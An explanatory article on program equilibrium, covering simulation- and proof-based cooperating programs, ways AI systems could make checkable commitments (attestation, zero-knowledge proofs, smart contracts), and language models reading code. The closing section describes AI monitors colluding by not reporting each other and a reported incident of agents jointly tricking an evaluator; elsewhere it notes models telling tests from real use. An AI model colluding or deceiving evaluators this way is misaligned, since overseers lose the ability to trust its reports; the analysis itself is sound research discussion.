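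This doesn't work if the players must punish one particular player. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, player 1 can punish only by taking 3 from player 2 and giving it to player 3, or the reverse. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and finds a defection, that single simulation doesn't show whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player 3.

### A shared random sequence

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. The first number below ε determines where all the simulations stop. Suppose that ε = 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.05, so each program simulates three earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game. It does this by running all the players' programs on shortened copies of the sequence:

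| Round | Sequence that the programs receive |
|---|---|
| 1 (simulated) | 0.02, … |
| 2 (simulated) | 0.88, 0.02, … |
| 3 (simulated) | 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, … |
| 4 (the real game) | 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, … |

In round 1 the programs move without simulating anything. In each later round they respond to the full history, which shows who defected first, so they can follow grim trigger or any other computable repeated-game strategy.

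The programs halt with probability 1, but a naive implementation repeats the same simulations many times. At ε = 0.05, there are 19 earlier rounds on average. With three players and that many rounds, a single program would start 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, runs, even though only 57 of the simulations are distinct, one per player per round. If the program stores each simulation's result, the average running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided the strategies themselves are quick to compute.

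A program that reads private random numbers might still act differently in the real game than in the simulation. Cooper and colleagues' programs therefore replace such a program's simulated action with a special symbol, and the other players can punish its use.

Cooper and colleagues use these programs to prove a folk theorem. An equilibrium can reach any payoffs the players could achieve by randomising, as long as each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. The players can coordinate their randomising, which they can't do in Tennenholtz's theorem.

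The drawback is that the players have to agree on a source of random numbers and how to use it, when simulation was supposed to spare them from agreeing on details in advance. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld accepts that the original ε-grounded programs didn't have this problem. If players choose slightly different values of ε, their programs still halt but no longer match a repeated game exactly.

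### What simulation cannot reach alone

Without a shared sequence, each program can pass private random numbers to its simulations. The programs still halt, but they simulate different histories. Player 1 may defect in player 2's simulation while everyone cooperates in player 3's, so the two programs may fail to punish together.

If each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a folk theorem still holds for payoffs that the players can reach without coordinating their randomising.

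Simulation also helps when only one player needs to simulate the other. Suppose that player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. Suppose also that player 2's program always returns the $4, and that player 1's program simulates it before deciding whether to send. If player 1 simulated it only once, player 2 could earn $2.25 on average instead of $2 by switching to a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. If player 1 simulates it twice and sends the money only if both simulations return the $4, no such switch is profitable.

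But simulation without shared randomness cannot reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues prove this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, and if several defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers enforce a split that leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. The proof that the pirates cannot sustain 10 each runs as follows:

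1. Treat the greatest depth of a program's simulations as its round number. This number is random, and a program can detect only deviations that occur in earlier rounds.
2. Let $t$ be the latest round that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4. Suppose that pirate 1 switches to a program that defects from round $t$ onwards.
3. The others cannot deter this by defecting, because pirate 1 would still average at least 14 × 3/4 = 10.5.
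4. They could both hire lawyers. Pirate 1 gains 4 from an unpunished defection and loses 1 if both lawyers appear. Even if pirate 3 always hired one, pirate 2 would have to do so with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 2's program must therefore reach round $t+1$ with at least that probability.
5. Now suppose instead that pirate 2 defects from round $t+1$ onwards. By the same argument, pirate 1's program must reach round $t+2$ with probability at least 3/4. But $t$ was the latest round it reaches with that probability, which is a contradiction.

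The result covers all programs that use the other players' code only by running it, provided that they halt no matter what actions the others choose. Cooper and colleagues also restrict the inputs on which a program may run its opponents, because otherwise a program could compare text indirectly by simulating how an opponent plays against CliqueBot. Nobody has yet determined exactly which payoffs simulation can reach without shared randomness.

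### Proof meets simulation

Programs that use proofs can also cooperate with programs that use simulation. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld shows that FairBot, CIMCIC, the ε-grounded FairBot and a slightly modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another. Any two of them form a program equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3.

For FairBot against the ε-grounded FairBot, the proof takes four steps:

1. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
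2. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates.
3. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. FairBot finds it, and both programs cooperate.

CIMCIC searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, so it needs only the first step, with itself in place of FairBot.

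PrudentBot has to change because it requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The modified version requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least $\theta$. At ε = 0.05, the two programs cooperate if $\theta$ is at most 0.95. If $\theta$ is higher, PrudentBot defects and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates 5% of the time.

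These results are stronger evidence of robustness than cooperation between two differently written FairBots, because the players use different methods. But researchers designed all four programs to cooperate in the same simple game. Oesterheld told AXRP that robustness is still an intuitive notion without a formal definition. He also expects that combining proofs with ε-grounding would give a full folk theorem when players share randomness, though nobody has published a proof.

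The main advantage of simulation is that it works on opponents that are hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but a program can still run the network. Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but doubts that anyone could prove things about many practical programs. Proof also has advantages, since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, and a proof about a slow opponent can be short even when running that opponent would take hours.

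Like FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld is unsure how much this matters. A player might choose at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that tests behaviour against the second, and so on. Defecting against CooperateBot would then be risky, because the encounter might be a simulation run by one of the other programs. But in a tournament, Oesterheld would mostly try to exploit CooperateBots, because they are more likely to come from a careless author than from such a scheme.

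## Whether AI systems can make commitments that others can check

In a program game, a shared computer guarantees that the code each player shows is the code that runs. Two companies whose AI systems deal with each other over the internet have no such computer. Before one system's program can serve as a commitment, the other side needs to know three things:

1. The code on show is the code that runs.
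2. Nobody can replace or override it before it acts.
3. A reader can tell what it will do.

### Is the code on show the code that runs?

A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the hash. An AI company can publish the hash of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone who later receives the weights can check that they match the hash. But a company that keeps its weights secret could publish the hash of one model and run another, so others also need evidence that the running model is the one that was hashed.

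Trusted hardware is one way for AI systems to make commitments that others can check. Some chips can run software in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a report containing a measurement, in effect a hash, of the software it loaded at launch. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that without attestation, an attacker could run a different program and pass it off as the legitimate one.

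Attestation has fairly low overhead. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that running a language model under protection reduced its speed by about 1–3% on a well-configured system. The loss was 30–40% with standard software and 10–13% for training on eight chips. They measured the slowdown but did not test whether the protection works.

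Someone with physical access to a machine can forge its attestation, the signed report of what software it is running. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the secret signing keys of machines that Intel's attestation system rated as fully trusted. They could then sign reports for any software, and they passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs with no protection. Intel cannot fix this with an update to existing chips, and both Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their protection covers. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on one generation of AMD chips that doesn't need physical access.

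Anyone who relies on attestation therefore also has to trust whoever controls the machine. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for better hardware unrealistic and proposes that the organisation running a machine sign a certificate for its chip. Checking the certificate takes about five milliseconds, but the certificate helps only if the organisation guards the machine.

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on cryptography instead. The model's owner publishes a commitment to the weights (a fingerprint, such as a hash) and attaches a proof to each answer. The proof shows that the committed model computed the answer from the given input, without revealing the weights. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the reader also checks that the commitment belongs to the model the owner announced.

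Such proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a prompt of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Another handled 174 tokens a minute for a model with 124 million parameters and 86 tokens a minute for one with 270 million. But they also list a system from the vendor Attestable that reaches 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model on a single chip. These figures come from different hardware and security settings, so they are not directly comparable. If Attestable's speed carries over to other models, computing time will soon stop being the main obstacle.

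Checking an AI system's answer can be much faster if the checker accepts less than a full proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to verify. The paper's lighter method records the whole computation in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along a path through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds, but a single check could miss cheating outside that path.

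A smart contract is a program that all the computers in a blockchain network run, so no single operator can fake the result. Running a large neural network this way would be far too expensive. A smart contract can instead check a proof or an attestation report from a model that runs elsewhere, but it would also accept a forged report.

### Can anyone replace it before it acts?

A player could show a cooperative program, wait for the other player to commit, and then run a different one. A published hash exposes the switch only if someone checks which program ran. A zero-knowledge proof that the promised program ran usually arrives with the program's output, which is too late if the output has already caused harm. The players could avoid this by letting an action take effect only if its proof is valid. For example, a smart contract could hold both players' money and accept only moves that come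 with a valid proof.

Attestation covers the software loaded at launch. If that software accepts updates or new instructions, its behaviour can change while the attestation report remains genuine. A language model's behaviour also depends on its operator's instructions and the tools it can use, so much of it can't be checked from a hash of the weights alone. The owner can also switch the machine off, and outside a program game, someone would have to enforce a penalty for that.

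Smart contracts are the best at making commitments that others can check. Once a contract is on the blockchain, nobody can change it unless its developers built in a way to do so, and readers can check its code for one. But a contract controls only what is on the blockchain, so it can release a digital payment but can't make a supplier deliver goods.

An owner who rules out changes to a program can no longer correct its mistakes. This matters more for an AI system than for a ten-line program, because even its owner may not know what the AI system will do.

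### Can a reader tell what it will do?

Hashes, attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and smart contracts don't show how a neural network will respond to a new input. A hash only identifies the model, and attestation only shows which model is running. A zero-knowledge proof shows how the model answered one input, but not how it would answer another. A smart contract may be short enough to read, but reading it doesn't reveal the decision if the contract leaves that to a neural network.

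CliqueBot is an exception, because it only needs to know whether its opponent is identical to itself, and comparing hashes is enough for that. If the hash covers the entire program, including the rule "cooperate if the hashes match", a match shows that the opponent follows the same rule. Two companies running the same publicly available model with the same instructions could cooperate on this basis. As with CliqueBot, though, one extra space in the instructions would break the match.

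*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls a neural network's weights incomprehensible to other agents. A network has millions or billions of weights, and different weights can produce the same behaviour. Ordinary code is easier to read, but by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has a given behaviour. A reader can still verify particular programs, especially simple ones. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot cooperates only if it can verify that its opponent will cooperate, so it may defect against an opponent that would have cooperated but has tangled code. This gives players a reason to write programs that others can understand.

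A reader can also run a program that is too complicated to analyse, but, as Duclaux and colleagues note, the program can behave differently on any input the reader did not try. Testing therefore deters bad behaviour only if the program cannot distinguish a test from the real interaction. The ε-grounded FairBot meets this requirement by giving its simulated opponent the same input that the real opponent receives. A company that sends test questions to a rival's model has no guarantee that the model cannot distinguish them from real use.

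### Contracts, escrow and bylaws

People made conditional commitments long before they had computers. If someone breaks a contract, the other party can sue. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Several US states have passed laws that give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but the laws take effect only when the states that have passed them hold a majority of the electoral votes.

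Escrow can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma without any programs. Suppose each player deposits 2 with a third party, who keeps the deposit of anyone who defects. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, getting 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator and −1 instead of −2 against a defector.

Published bylaws resemble source code more closely. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that each have a policy of cooperating once they know the other will. Representatives inspect the other side's policies, culture and staff, and both institutions sign a "cooperative affidavit" predicting that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. Reading it is enough to make them cooperate, much as two DupocBots cooperate because each finds a proof that the other will. The affidavit isn't a contract and adds no penalties. But if two institutions cooperate only because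 neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, inspections could lead both to defect, as two CupodBots do.

Bylaws are much weaker evidence than source code, because members can amend them and staff can ignore them. In principle, a program carries out its text exactly, and a reader can run it thousands of times in the same situation, which nobody can do with a board of directors. It can also respond to another program's code in milliseconds, without waiting for a court.

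The objection is that in both cases the commitment is credible only because of a trusted third party. Someone has to guarantee that the code shown is the code that runs, and players who trust that party could have used escrow instead. Evidence about attestation supports this objection. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual reviewed the three largest cloud providers and concluded that with all of them "you trust the operator".

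The objection seems right about attestation, but the third party has much less to do than an escrow agent. An escrow agent must find out who defected and hold enough money to deter defection, while a party that vouches for a computer needs to know nothing about the game. The players can also rely less on any one operator by running the same program with several, since one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the operator's account of the computation, though someone still has to make the resulting action take effect.

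### How much the programs need to know

Real programs will often have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial transparency by giving each program a probability for each opponent it might face, instead of the opponent's code.

Sometimes this information is useless. Suppose that a player can always swap a program for another that looks the same to the opponent and takes whatever action the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues say that such a player has *undetectable deviations*. If both players have them, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the base game, at least when nobody randomises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the argument is short:

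1. Suppose that two programs cooperate with each other.
2. Player 1 switches to a program that looks the same but defects.
3. Player 2's program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates.
4. Player 1 now gets 3 instead of 2, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

Only mutual defection survives this argument. Information about a program therefore helps only if it reveals something about what the program will do.

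Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency using eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Each program cooperates if it is confident enough that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full transparency.

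When programs require 80% confidence, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appears at 0.48. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common, and every population ended in full cooperation from 0.48 upwards. When programs required 50% confidence, the threshold was 0.14 for information about their behaviour and 0.07 for information about their text. Programs that require certainty need full transparency.

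The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs, so they are not estimates for real AI systems. They also depend on the unsettled assumption that a proof of a search's failure never fits within that search's own limit. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

A program that requires certainty about its opponent will rarely cooperate outside a mathematical model, but one that accepts less can be wrong. The version of DupocBot that works from probabilities, unlike the original, can be exploited.

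### Language models as readers and authors

Language models can read programs without proving anything about them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They removed comments and replaced the strategies' names so that a model couldn't recognise tit for tat by its label. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84.2% when they also scrambled all the other names in the code.

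A language model's predictions might be accurate enough to support cooperation. Suppose that a player cooperates whenever a language model predicts that the opponent will cooperate, and that the model is right 88% of the time, whether the opponent cooperates or defects. With the standard payoffs, an opponent that cooperates gets 1.64 on average, and one that defects gets 0.36. But an opponent could test many defecting programs on the same language model and submit one that fools it. FairBot can't be fooled this way if its proof system is sound.

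Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on the language model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program, and the two new programs played ten rounds. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

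The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 points when the opponent takes one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which type of agent would spread in a population. Payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

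This is weak evidence about program equilibrium. Because the games were repeated, reciprocity could sustain cooperation without code reading, and to a large extent it seems to have done so. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Newer models have surpassed both o4-mini and Kimi K2, so current language models would probably score higher on accuracy. It's harder to guess how stronger models would change the results of the games.

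Lin and colleagues propose that agents use language models as approximate interpreters of one another's policies. Each agent's policy is ordinary code instead of a neural network. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes a response to it, and improves the response using the results of games and software tests. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a cooperative foraging task. The players' interests largely coincide in such games, so the results don't show whether the method can sustain cooperation when a player could gain by defecting.

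### Threats, incompatible demands and collusion

A player who can use a program to make a credible promise can also use one to make a credible threat. Suppose player 2 commits first and shows player 1 a program that nobody can change. The program cooperates with probability 0.4 if player 1's program always cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Player 1 gets 0.2 on average by always cooperating and at most 0 by refusing, so player 1 gives in and player 2 gets 2.6 on average. Tennenholtz's theorem already allowed unequal bargains, but here player 2 can impose one by moving first.

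If both players make this demand at the same time, neither program always cooperates, so both defect and get 0. The players can't back down, because the threats are credible only if nobody can change the programs. A player could submit a program that gives in to a rival demand, but then anyone who reads that program has a reason to make such a demand.

Cooperation between the players can also harm everyone else. Two shops could use pricing programs that keep prices high as long as each can verify that the other will too. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned about AI systems that monitor each other. Suppose each of two systems gains by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better if neither reports. They then face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent.

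Duclaux and colleagues motivate their work with a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, but the incident does not show that they had verified each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that developers should control what such systems can learn about each other. This would make collusion harder, but it would also hinder cooperation that users want. It may also do little to stop copies of the same model from coordinating, because they can predict each other fairly well without seeing any code.
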